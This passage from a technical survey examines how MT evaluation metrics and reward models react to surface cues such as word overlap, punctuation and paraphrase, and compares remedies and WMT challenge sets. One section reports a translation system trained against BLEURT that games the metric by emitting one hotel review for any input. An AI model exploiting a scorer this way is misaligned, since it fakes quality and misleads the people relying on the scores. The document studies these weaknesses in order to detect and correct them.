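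Behnke and colleagues therefore looked for translations where fluency and accuracy differ. One of them, a native German speaker, found 145 fluent but inadequate translations among the 1,000 in the English–German test set. The rating guidelines allow at most 70 points for such translations, but the human raters had given more than half of them a higher score, and the average was 81. The model overrated them too. Part of its bias may therefore come from copying the raters' mistake, which a correlation with those ratings can't reveal. However, only one person decided which translations were inadequate.

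### Replacing an input with an unrelated one

Replacing the source with an unrelated one is a stronger test than removing it, because an unrelated source contradicts the translation. In *Source-Free MT Evaluation Is Not MT Evaluation*, Gain, Appicharla and Ekbal (2026) took 6,902 good translations from 14 language directions and replaced either the source or the reference with one from another example, leaving the translation unchanged. Lower scores are better for MetricX.

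| Metric | Original inputs | Unrelated source | Unrelated reference | Cases where the reference mattered more |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| COMET | 0.882 | 0.840 | 0.446 | 99.5% |
| xCOMET-XXL | 0.846 | 0.438 | 0.236 | 96.2% |
| MetricX-24-Hybrid-XL | 3.23 | 12.47 | 15.59 | 74.9% |

COMET uses the source, since replacing it with an unrelated one lowered the score in 98% of cases. But the average drop was only 0.04, compared with 0.44 for an unrelated reference. Both replacements had a large effect on the scores of the two newer metrics. For translations into English, the MetricX penalty was 13.6 points for an unrelated reference and 8.1 for an unrelated source. For translations out of English, the penalties were almost equal, at 10.7 and 10.8. Gain and colleagues suggest that the metric may rely more on whichever text is in English, but they had no language pairs without English to test this.

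They also cite a 2024 experiment by Xu Huang and others that used GPT-3.5 Turbo, now long outdated, as the judge. It ranked systems with an accuracy of 0.891 when given the translation and reference, and 0.876 when also given the source.

Gain and colleagues argue that the source should matter most, because it defines what the translation must convey. Their results show that COMET falls far short of this standard, but they don't show which features of the reference it depends on. An unrelated reference differs from the original in meaning, vocabulary and often length. Using a paraphrase that shares few words with the original reference would separate the effect of wording from that of meaning.

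### How much of a score word overlap explains

Regression can estimate the influence of several features at once on existing translations. Kaster, Zhao and Eger (2021), in *Global Explainability of BERT-Based Evaluation Metrics by Disentangling along Linguistic Factors*, modelled a metric's score for two texts *x* and *y* as

$$m(x,y) = \alpha\,\text{sem} + \beta\,\text{syn} + \gamma\,\text{lex} + \delta\,\text{morph} + \varepsilon .$$

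The semantic score is a human rating of how well the hypothesis expresses the reference's meaning. The syntactic score compares the shapes of the two sentences' parse trees, ignoring the words. The lexical score is the share of words that match (BLEU on single words only), and the morphological score compares word vectors adjusted to reflect features such as tense. The table gives the coefficients for WMT translations into English from 2015 to 2017. SBERT compares one vector per sentence, and *R*² is the share of the variation in scores that the regression explains.

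| Metric | Meaning | Syntax | Word overlap | Morphology | *R*² |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERTScore | 0.27 | 0.16 | 0.61 | −0.01 | 0.74 |
| BLEURT | 0.48 | 0.07 | 0.30 | 0.05 | 0.57 |
| SBERT | 0.37 | −0.02 | 0.22 | 0.22 | 0.42 |

All the variables are measured in standard deviations. If two translations are equal in the other three respects, the one whose word overlap is one standard deviation higher will tend to have a BERTScore 0.61 standard deviations higher. Kaster and colleagues conclude that all these metrics are sensitive to word overlap, much as BLEU is.

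Noise in the human ratings could produce part of this effect. Suppose a metric measures true quality perfectly, and true quality correlates at 0.71 with the ratings and 0.6 with word overlap. If the raters' errors are random, the regression will give meaning a coefficient of 0.55 and overlap one of 0.37, because overlap contains information about quality that the noisy ratings miss. BLEURT's coefficients are close to these, so they are weak evidence that it relies on shared words. The evidence is stronger for BERTScore, whose coefficient for overlap is more than twice its coefficient for meaning. BERTScore also works by matching tokens, so shared words raise its score by design.

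For metrics that compare a Chinese source directly with an English translation, the regression explained only 30–39% of the variation, too little to say what drives their scores.

Kaster and colleagues also tested metrics on two altered versions of each sentence. One was a paraphrase in different words, and the other kept the words but shuffled the nouns, turning a "lobster dive" into a "dive lobster". On 1,452 news sentences, the metrics clearly scored the shuffled versions higher. The average word overlap was 0.49 for the paraphrases and 0.99 for the shuffled versions. On 100 sentence pairs from PAWS, where the gap in overlap was much smaller (0.84 and 0.94), the metrics tended to score the paraphrases higher. One would expect this if overlap affects the scores, although the data sets also differ in other ways. For example, the news sentences and their paraphrases were machine translations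 from German.

### A hotel review that BLEURT scores highly against any reference

Training a translation system on a metric can expose cues that nobody thought to test, because the system learns whatever raises the score. In *BLEURT Has Universal Translations*, Yan, Wang and colleagues (2023) first trained systems in the ordinary way, then used minimum risk training, which makes high-scoring candidate translations more probable.

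Training an English–German system on BLEURT raised its BLEURT score by 15% but reduced its BLEU score to zero. The system had begun to produce the same hotel review for unrelated sentences. Two versions of the review, differing by one capital letter, made up 1,075 of its 3,003 test translations. The review praises a hotel's location and staff in stilted German and contains the non-word "hilfehilfsbereit" (roughly "help-helpful"). BLEURT scored it 0.90 when the reference translation was "a" and 0.87 when it was "123".

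Training on BARTScore led to a similar collapse, with "Mallorca!" repeated many times. Training on COMET didn't cause a collapse, though BLEU fell by 15%. COMET could still have faults that this training didn't expose, or that the other metrics share. *Pitfalls and Outlooks in Using COMET* mistakenly describes the universal translations as a finding about COMET.

Yan and colleagues found many hotel reviews in the translation system's training data. They suspect that BLEURT learned to score such text too highly because some of its own training data came from similar collections. This is plausible, but they did not retrain BLEURT without the reviews. Matched edits would be an easier check. A tester could change the hotel to a restaurant, correct the non-word, remove the abbreviations or cut the review to one sentence, then score each version against the same unrelated references. If only the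 change of subject lowered the score, the cue would be the hotel topic.

### What COMET learns from its training data

*Pitfalls and Outlooks in Using COMET* reports a retraining experiment, which the work on BLEURT lacks. The researchers trained versions of COMET on different parts of the human ratings and compared their average scores on the same test translations. With all the ratings, the average was 0.770 for both English–German and English–Chinese. Removing the lowest-rated quarter of the English–German training data raised the English–German average to 0.790 and left the English–Chinese average unchanged. Removing the highest-rated quarter of the English–Chinese training data lowered the English–Chinese average to 0.751. COMET had therefore learned the typical score for each language pair, which is one reason its scores are not comparable between languages. Zhang, Xu and colleagues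 found a similar effect of length in MetricX-24.

The researchers also trained a version of COMET with the year of the WMT competition written before each translation. The average human rating was 0.721 for 2019 and 0.749 for 2021. At test time, they put different years before the same translations. The average score was 0.737 with "2019" and 0.749 with "2021". Changing only the year moved the average by 1.2 points out of 100, enough to make one system look better than another.

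The year is an artificial cue, because ordinary COMET has no such labels. The experiment shows that COMET can learn such a cue, but it doesn't show that COMET has learned any particular one. The researchers also suggest that the metric predicts further improvement in later years. The scores don't really support this, since the average for "2024" was 0.739, lower than the average for "2021".

Scoring empty translations tests the unmodified metrics on partial input. An empty translation should always get the same score, but the scores varied from sentence to sentence. CometKiwi receives only the source and the translation, so the variation in its scores must come from the source. In 8 of 550 German–English cases, it scored an empty translation above a real one.

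### Human translations and informal wording

COMET was trained mainly on ratings of machine translations, with human translations as references. It could therefore score a human translation too low when one is used as the hypothesis, simply because the text doesn't resemble machine output.

Such low scores occur in literary translation. *AI translation of literary texts is "fine"* (2026) compares readers' preferences with QE metric scores. Readers who agreed with each other usually preferred the human translation, but the metrics favoured the machine translation. Averaged over paragraphs, CometKiwi gave the machine versions 0.760 and the human versions 0.722, while MetricX-QE gave the machine versions 5.18 penalty points and the human versions 5.67. Kendall's correlation with readers' preferences was −0.32 for CometKiwi and −0.22 for MetricX-QE.

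The metrics therefore rank the translations in the wrong order, but the cause is uncertain. Literary translators often depart from the source's sentence structure, and a metric may penalise those departures rather than human wording itself. Readers may also value aspects of style that the metrics' training ratings hardly covered. The result may not extend to ordinary text, where machine translations can deserve the higher score, as the subtitle of *REBEAL* suggests. A controlled test would have translators make some passages more literal, then compare the scores of the original translations with those of the more literal versions that readers consider equally good.

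*Pitfalls and Outlooks in Using COMET* comes closer to such a test with translationese, the stiff wording typical of translated text. The researchers replaced WMT references with Freitag and colleagues' free paraphrases. COMET's scores fell sharply, but its ranking of the systems hardly changed (Kendall's correlation was 0.98). When GPT-4o paraphrased the hypotheses instead, CometKiwi's ranking changed more than COMET-22's. Nobody checked whether those paraphrases were as good as the originals, so some of the changes in ranking may have been correct.

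The evidence on informal wording is also indirect. In *Beyond "To whom it may concern"* (2026), adding instructions about audience and purpose raised an LLM judge's scores for translations but lowered xCOMET-XL's by 0.014 to 0.049. The two metrics disagreed on 21–50% of conversations and social media texts, compared with about 10% of more formal texts. The researchers noticed that xCOMET-XL gave lower scores to better but more informal translations. However, some of the references were rather formal, so xCOMET-XL may have penalised translations for differing from the reference, not for being informal.

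### Which cues have controlled evidence

Evidence is controlled here if researchers changed the suspected cue, in the text or in the training data, and kept the rest nearly constant.

| Suspected cue | Evidence | Controlled? |
|---|---|---|
| Final punctuation, in COMET and BLEURT | Jwalapuram added or deleted a single mark | yes |
| Answer format, in reward models | Wu and colleagues swapped the formats | yes |
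| Typical rating of a language pair, in COMET | retraining on selected ratings | yes |
| Length, in MetricX-24 | retraining on errors per unit of length reduced the bias | yes |
| Word overlap, in BERTScore | regression, supported by tests with paraphrases | partly |
| Token splitting, in COMET-22 | forced splits harmed language models, but nobody tried them on COMET | no |
| Fluency, in MonoTransQuest | predictions without the source | no |
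| Hotel reviews, in BLEURT | similar text in the training data | no |
| Human or informal wording, in QE metrics and xCOMET-XL | comparisons of existing translations | no |

Word frequency is not in the table, because none of the synonym tests separated it from token splitting and overlap with the reference.

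## Training metrics to ignore surface changes and testing them again

A developer who knows that a surface cue affects a metric can correct the scores afterwards, as COMET-QN does for script, or retrain the metric. Retraining on errors per unit of length reduced MetricX-24's bias against long passages, but it addresses only length. Other remedies aim at many cues at once by adding edited texts to the training data, giving the metric extra inputs, or changing the loss, the quantity that training minimises.

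### Adding edited texts to the training data

Ordinary rating data contain few pairs of nearly identical translations, so a metric has little chance to learn which small differences matter. Synthetic data can supply such pairs. In 2020, before training BLEURT on human ratings, its developers pretrained it on millions of pairs, each made of a Wikipedia sentence and a version altered by filling in masked words, back-translating or deleting words. BLEURT learned to predict several automatic signals for each pair, including the BLEU score, the BERTScore and whether one sentence entails the other. This exposes the model to small edits, but it doesn't directly teach it to ignore edits that keep the meaning, because BLEU also falls when a synonym replaces a word.

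Alves, Rei and colleagues (2022), in *Robust MT evaluation with Sentence-level Multilingual Augmentation*, present SMAUG, a program that turns good translations into ones with a serious error. It makes five kinds of edit:

- To change a name, it masks one named entity and has the language model mT5 fill the gap.
- To change a number, it does the same with a string of digits.
- To reverse the meaning, it has a model called Polyjuice negate a verb, then uses an NLI model to check that the new sentence contradicts the old one.
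- To add content, it has mT5 insert text in up to three random places, with a minimum of about eight new words.
- To remove content, it deletes the text between two punctuation marks.

Automatic checks discard some failures, such as when mT5 produces the original name, but the researchers still had to filter the results by hand to build a test set of 632 cases for WMT in 2022. In each case, a metric had to score a machine translation above a copy of the reference with one error. The older metrics mostly scored the damaged copy higher. QE metrics did better than reference-based ones because words shared with the reference could not inflate their scores.

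All five edits damage the meaning, so training on them can make a metric more sensitive but gives it no examples of changes to ignore. The metric might also learn to detect patterns in mT5's output instead of wrong facts. Alves and colleagues noticed that mT5 often began its text with a stray punctuation mark, which they removed. A metric trained on the raw output could have learned to associate stray marks with wrong names. Adding harmless edits made by mT5 would reduce this risk, because the same patterns would then appear in both good and bad translations.

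### Adding word overlap to a learned metric

Glushkova, Zerva and Martins (2023), in *BLEU Meets COMET*, started from the opposite problem. COMET often missed wrong names and numbers, which string metrics penalise because the characters don't match. They tried three ways of combining the two kinds of metric:

- A weighted average of the scores, with weights of 0.93 for COMET, 0.05 for chrF and 0.03 for BLEU.
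- BLEU and chrF scores as extra inputs to COMET's final network, which can learn when to use them.
- A tag on each token of the hypothesis, "OK" if it matches the reference and "BAD" if an editor would have to change it to reach the reference.

They compared these with a COMET model trained on data that was 40% SMAUG examples with wrong names and numbers. The table shows the average Kendall correlation with MQM ratings, and how often each version gave the better of two translations the higher score. The last two columns come from ACES, a challenge set with 36,476 examples in 146 language pairs. "Too general" means the worse translation is less specific than the source, and "untranslated" means it leaves text in the source language. The ACES percentages are converted from τ.

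| Version | Correlation | DEMETR, critical errors | DEMETR, minor errors | ACES, too general | ACES, untranslated |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| COMET | 0.321 | 95.8% | 92.2% | 54% | 85% |
| with SMAUG examples | 0.322 | 95.5% | 92.1% | 60% | 79% |
| weighted average | 0.317 | 96.9% | 93.8% | 48% | 95% |
| with BLEU and chrF inputs | 0.323 | 97.0% | 94.6% | 41% | 81% |
| with word tags | 0.334 | 96.5% | 96.4% | 56% | 84% |

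The word tags gave the best correlation and helped most with minor errors, many of which are typing errors. But they mark a correct synonym as "BAD", just like a wrong number, so using them may make COMET penalize synonyms more. DEMETR and ACES always compare a better translation with a worse one, so they don't measure how much a score changes after a harmless edit.

In the "too general" column, BLEU alone chose the better translation in only 7% of cases, so the worse translation usually shared more wording with the reference. When COMET also received the BLEU and chrF scores, its success rate fell from 54% to 41%. Adding word-overlap scores therefore makes sense when the main worry is wrong names and numbers, but not when good translations may be worded differently from the reference.

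### Penalising different scores for a paraphrase

Wu and colleagues, who built reWordBench, added invariance to the loss itself. They had Llama-3-70B paraphrase the responses in HelpSteer2, a collection of conversations rated by people. Let *R*(*x*, *y*) be the reward for response *y* to prompt *x*, *s* the human score and *ỹ* the paraphrase. Training minimises the average of

$$\big(R(x,y)-s\big)^2+\alpha\big(R(x,y)-R(x,\tilde y)\big)^2 .$$

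The first term is the usual squared error, and the second is a penalty for scoring the paraphrase differently. The researchers set α to 10. For comparison, they trained another model by plain data augmentation, which treats the paraphrase as one more example with the same human score:

$$\big(R(x,y)-s\big)^2+\big(R(x,\tilde y)-s\big)^2 .$$

Suppose the human score is 4. A model that scores the response 3.4 and its paraphrase 3.0 has a loss of 1.36 under augmentation and 1.96 under the penalty. A second model that scores both texts 3.0 has a loss of 2 under augmentation and 1 under the penalty. Augmentation therefore favours the first model, which is closer to the human score, while the penalty favours the second, which gives both texts the same score.

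The table shows ranking accuracy on RewardBench pairs before and after the reWordBench edits. The last three columns give the drop in accuracy, in points, for paraphrases, all other edits, and all edits together.

| Items | Training | Original | Edited | Loss, paraphrases | Loss, other edits | Loss, all edits |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chat | standard | 93.6% | 78.3% | 5.0 | 15.9 | 15.3 |
| Chat | augmentation | 93.0% | 80.8% | 3.1 | 12.7 | 12.2 |
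| Chat | penalty | 90.5% | 82.6% | 1.4 | 8.3 | 7.9 |
| Hard chat | standard | 70.6% | 54.1% | 6.6 | 17.1 | 16.6 |
| Hard chat | augmentation | 67.5% | 54.6% | 6.8 | 13.3 | 12.9 |
| Hard chat | penalty | 66.4% | 57.7% | 6.4 | 8.9 | 8.7 |
| Safety | standard | 84.6% | 75.3% | 11.8 | 9.1 | 9.2 |
| Safety | augmentation | 79.8% | 72.6% | 2.4 | 7.4 | 7.2 |
| Safety | penalty | 78.9% | 73.1% | 3.9 | 5.8 | 5.8 |
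| Reasoning | standard | 86.6% | 65.9% | 4.9 | 21.9 | 20.7 |
| Reasoning | augmentation | 85.2% | 67.0% | 4.9 | 19.3 | 18.2 |
| Reasoning | penalty | 84.9% | 69.1% | 5.5 | 16.6 | 15.8 |

The penalty reduced the accuracy loss on edited items in all four categories, but this loss also shrinks when accuracy on the original items falls. On hard chat items, the loss fell by 7.9 points, of which 4.2 came from lower accuracy on the original items and 3.6 from higher accuracy on the edited ones (the figures are rounded). On safety items, the penalty lowered accuracy on both, so the smaller loss is not an improvement. Wu and colleagues suggest that this is because HelpSteer2 contains no explicit safety examples. However, it contains no explicit coding or arithmetic examples either, and accuracy on edited reasoning items still rose.

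Surprisingly, training on paraphrases barely reduced the loss from paraphrases on hard chat items (6.6 to 6.4 points) but nearly halved the loss from other edits. On reasoning items, the loss from paraphrases even rose slightly. The penalty may therefore work more by making the model's rewards less sensitive to any small change in the input than by teaching the model what a paraphrase is. That would explain why the benefit carries over to quite different edits, but it is also a reason to check that the rewards are still sensitive to errors.

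### When the trade is worth making

On chat items, the penalty lowered accuracy by 3.1 points on ordinary inputs and raised it by 4.3 on edited ones. If a share *p* of a model's inputs resembles the edited items, the penalty helps overall when 4.3*p* is greater than 3.1(1 − *p*), or when *p* is above 42%. This threshold is about 54% for hard chat and about 35% for reasoning. On chat items, plain augmentation helps overall from a share of 19%, and the penalty does better than augmentation only above about 58%.

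A reward model would rarely receive that many inputs with ten quotation marks on each side. By this calculation, a model that only evaluates ordinary responses usually does better with augmentation or no remedy. However, some of the accuracy lost on the original items may have depended on surface cues that happened to match the right answers, as with the boxed answers in the mathematics problems, and losing that accuracy would do no harm.

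The calculation also assumes that the inputs stay the same, but they change when a reward model selects or trains another system. Wu and colleagues tested this use by sampling 64 responses per prompt and keeping the one with the highest reward. They also fine-tuned a language model on responses chosen this way. Responses chosen with the penalised model won up to 59% of comparisons against those chosen with the standard one. Llama-3-70B judged the comparisons and had also written the training paraphrases, so it may have favoured a reward model trained on its own wording. The result still supports using the penalty for selection and training, where a modest fall in benchmark accuracy matters less.

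The same loss would work for a regression metric such as COMET, with the source and reference in place of the prompt. But good translations often differ only in small details, so an α that suits chatbot responses could easily be too large for translations.

### Crome: pairs that differ in quality and pairs that tie

Srivastava, Singh and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics*, see two weaknesses in training on paraphrases. A rewrite may accidentally change the quality of the answer, and its changes of style may not resemble those that a reward model meets in practice. Their method, Crome, teaches sensitivity and invariance with separate kinds of pairs:

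1. A language model lists the attributes that make an answer good, such as factual accuracy and relevance. This list is the "causal rubric".
2. It rewrites an answer to make one attribute better or worse, which gives a pair with a known winner.
3. The researchers attach pairs of answers to an unrelated question and label them as ties, because neither answer is any use there.
4. They keep the new pairs that an ordinary reward model gets wrong or is unsure about, and train on these together with the original data.

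For a pair with a winner, the loss falls as the winner's reward rises above the other's. For a tie, with Δ as the difference between the two rewards and σ as the logistic function, the loss is

$$-\tfrac12\big[\log\sigma(\Delta)+\log\sigma(-\Delta)\big],$$

which is smallest when the rewards are equal. If a longer answer earns a higher reward even under a question that it doesn't address, the tie loss pushes that preference down. Nobody has to name length as a cue beforehand.

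reWordBench was not public at the time, so Srivastava and colleagues rebuilt it with advice from its creators. Their version has 23 edits, and their models use different training data, so the results are not comparable with the previous table. The next table compares models based on Gemma-2-9B, with Gemma-3-27B writing the new training pairs. RRM is an earlier method that also adds synthetic comparisons.

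| Training | RewardBench | reWordBench | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| standard | 80.61% | 59.97% | 20.64 |
| RRM | 82.53% | 64.68% | 17.85 |
| Crome | 85.15% | 67.90% | 17.25 |

Unlike the paraphrase penalty, Crome improved average accuracy on the original items. It beat RRM by 2.6 points on the originals and 3.2 points on the edited items, so most of its advantage over RRM is higher accuracy in general. Compared with standard training, it reduced the accuracy lost to the edits by 3.4 points. When the stronger Gemini 2.0 Flash wrote the training pairs, Crome did best on 21 of the 23 edits.

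Srivastava and colleagues also used Crome to choose among several responses, with GPT-4 judging the results. With 4 candidates, Crome's choice beat the standard model's in 28% of cases and lost in 14%. With 32 candidates, it won 45% and lost 22%. Excluding ties, it won 67% both times. Its advantage therefore stayed the same with more candidates, though one might expect it to grow if surface cues had increasingly skewed the standard model's choices.

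The researchers also tried other ties. Using paraphrases as ties worked better than using no ties. Rewriting the worse answer to match the better one's content, while keeping the worse answer's style, gave the best results on reWordBench. Unrelated questions gave the best results on RewardBench.

### How a remedy can hide real errors

The paraphrase penalty is zero for a model that gives every text the same reward. The squared error against human scores prevents this, but the model can still learn to give texts rewards that are too similar if some of the paraphrases contain errors.

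Suppose that 100 rated examples teach a metric that a wrong number should cost 5 points, and that 10 training paraphrases accidentally change a number. If the metric can learn only one deduction δ for wrong numbers, it will minimise

$$100(\delta-5)^2+10\alpha\delta^2, \qquad\text{which gives}\qquad \delta=\frac{500}{100+10\alpha}.$$

With α = 10, the deduction is 2.5 points, so ten bad paraphrases halve the deduction the metric would learn from a hundred correct examples alone. With plain augmentation (α = 1), the deduction is about 4.5 points. Real networks can learn from context when a number matters, so bad paraphrases may do less damage. But a strong penalty requires much cleaner paraphrases than augmentation does, and people should check at least a sample for changed facts.

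Crome's ties carry a similar risk. If the "unrelated" question overlaps with the answers' topic, Crome may label a correct answer and a false one as a tie. Its other pairs counteract this by rewarding factual accuracy directly.

Harmless edits alone can't reveal such damage, so each retest also needs edits that change the meaning, preferably small ones such as a changed number or a missing "not". RewardBench accuracy is only a partial check, because the two responses in each comparison often differ in many ways, and a model can rank them correctly without detecting a small error.

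The retest also needs to include kinds of edits that were absent from training. Glushkova and colleagues trained COMET on SMAUG examples of wrong names and numbers. Its success rate rose from 67% to 76% on unwanted additions but fell from 85% to 79% on untranslated text. A test limited to names and numbers would have missed both changes.

A tester could check a metric trained on paraphrases with new harmless edits, such as contractions, changes between British and American spelling, and numbers written as words. The damaging edits could be reversed negations and swapped names. The tester also has to run the original metric on the same edits. Training each version a second time would show how much the results vary by chance.

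### How WMT runs challenge sets

Developers who test their own remedy may choose edits that suit it. WMT's challenge sets reduce this problem because other people choose the edits. WMT divides the work into three rounds:

1. In the Breaking Round, participants called Breakers submit sources, translations and, if they wish, references that they expect metrics to score wrongly.
2. In the Scoring Round, the organisers add these cases to the main test data. The metric developers, called Builders, score everything together, and the organisers run the baseline metrics.
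3. In the Analysis Round, the Breakers receive all the scores and work out what went wrong.

Builders can't easily tune a metric to a challenge set, because they receive it with the rest of the test data. In 2026 they had from 23 July to 2 August to submit their scores. But the submission format includes the challenge set's name in every segment's identifier, so Builders could recognise the cases unless the organisers remove the name. Builders may also skip languages outside the official list. The Breakers had little time to analyse the scores, since WMT returned them on 3 August and papers were due on 7 August.

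Of the four challenge sets in the 2025 round, GAMBIT+ is the largest and the closest to an invariance test. Its source texts mention a person's occupation without indicating gender, and each has a masculine and a feminine translation that differ only in gender. The two translations are equally correct, so their scores should be nearly the same. Lavie and colleagues report a statistically significant difference for every metric analysed. With over 8,500 pairs per language combination, even small differences can be statistically significant, so their size matters more. The average gap, on a normalised scale, was over 100% for UvA-MT and over 70% for rankedCOMET, but below 4% for the Polycand and Polyic metrics. Most metrics favoured masculine forms overall, but often favoured feminine ones for jobs such as nursing and cleaning.

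Polycand-2 thus had one of the smallest gender gaps, but in MSLC25, another of the four sets, it usually scored American spelling higher than British. A metric that ignores one kind of change evidently doesn't always ignore another, although the score differences between spellings may have been tiny.

CoDrift tested sensitivity instead, using translations that begin correctly and then drift into fluent but irrelevant text. QE metrics including CometKiwi and MetricX often gave these translations high scores. The fourth set, SSA-MTE, measured agreement with human ratings for African languages. The 2025 round therefore had no dedicated test of harmless changes in spelling, punctuation or wording, apart from the spelling pairs in MSLC25.

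The 2026 round seems to have had a similar focus. The programme in Machine Translate's *WMT26* lists QEbreak, an audit of how metrics treat omissions and additions; FECE, a challenge set on correcting errors; and AGGREE, which concerns scores for single segments. Another paper measures gender bias across occupations. None of these titles mentions punctuation, synonyms or paraphrases. The programme also includes Salvin and Hingmire's study of romanised text, but as a research paper outside the challenge-set procedure. The official 2026 results in *Hy-MT3* measure agreement with human ratings on the main test data, so they don't show how metrics handle such changes.

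A broader test would fit within WMT's limit of one million tokens per participant. If each sentence has about 30 tokens, a group containing a source, a reference, a good translation, a harmless edit and a damaging edit would use about 150 tokens, and a thousand groups would use about 150,000.
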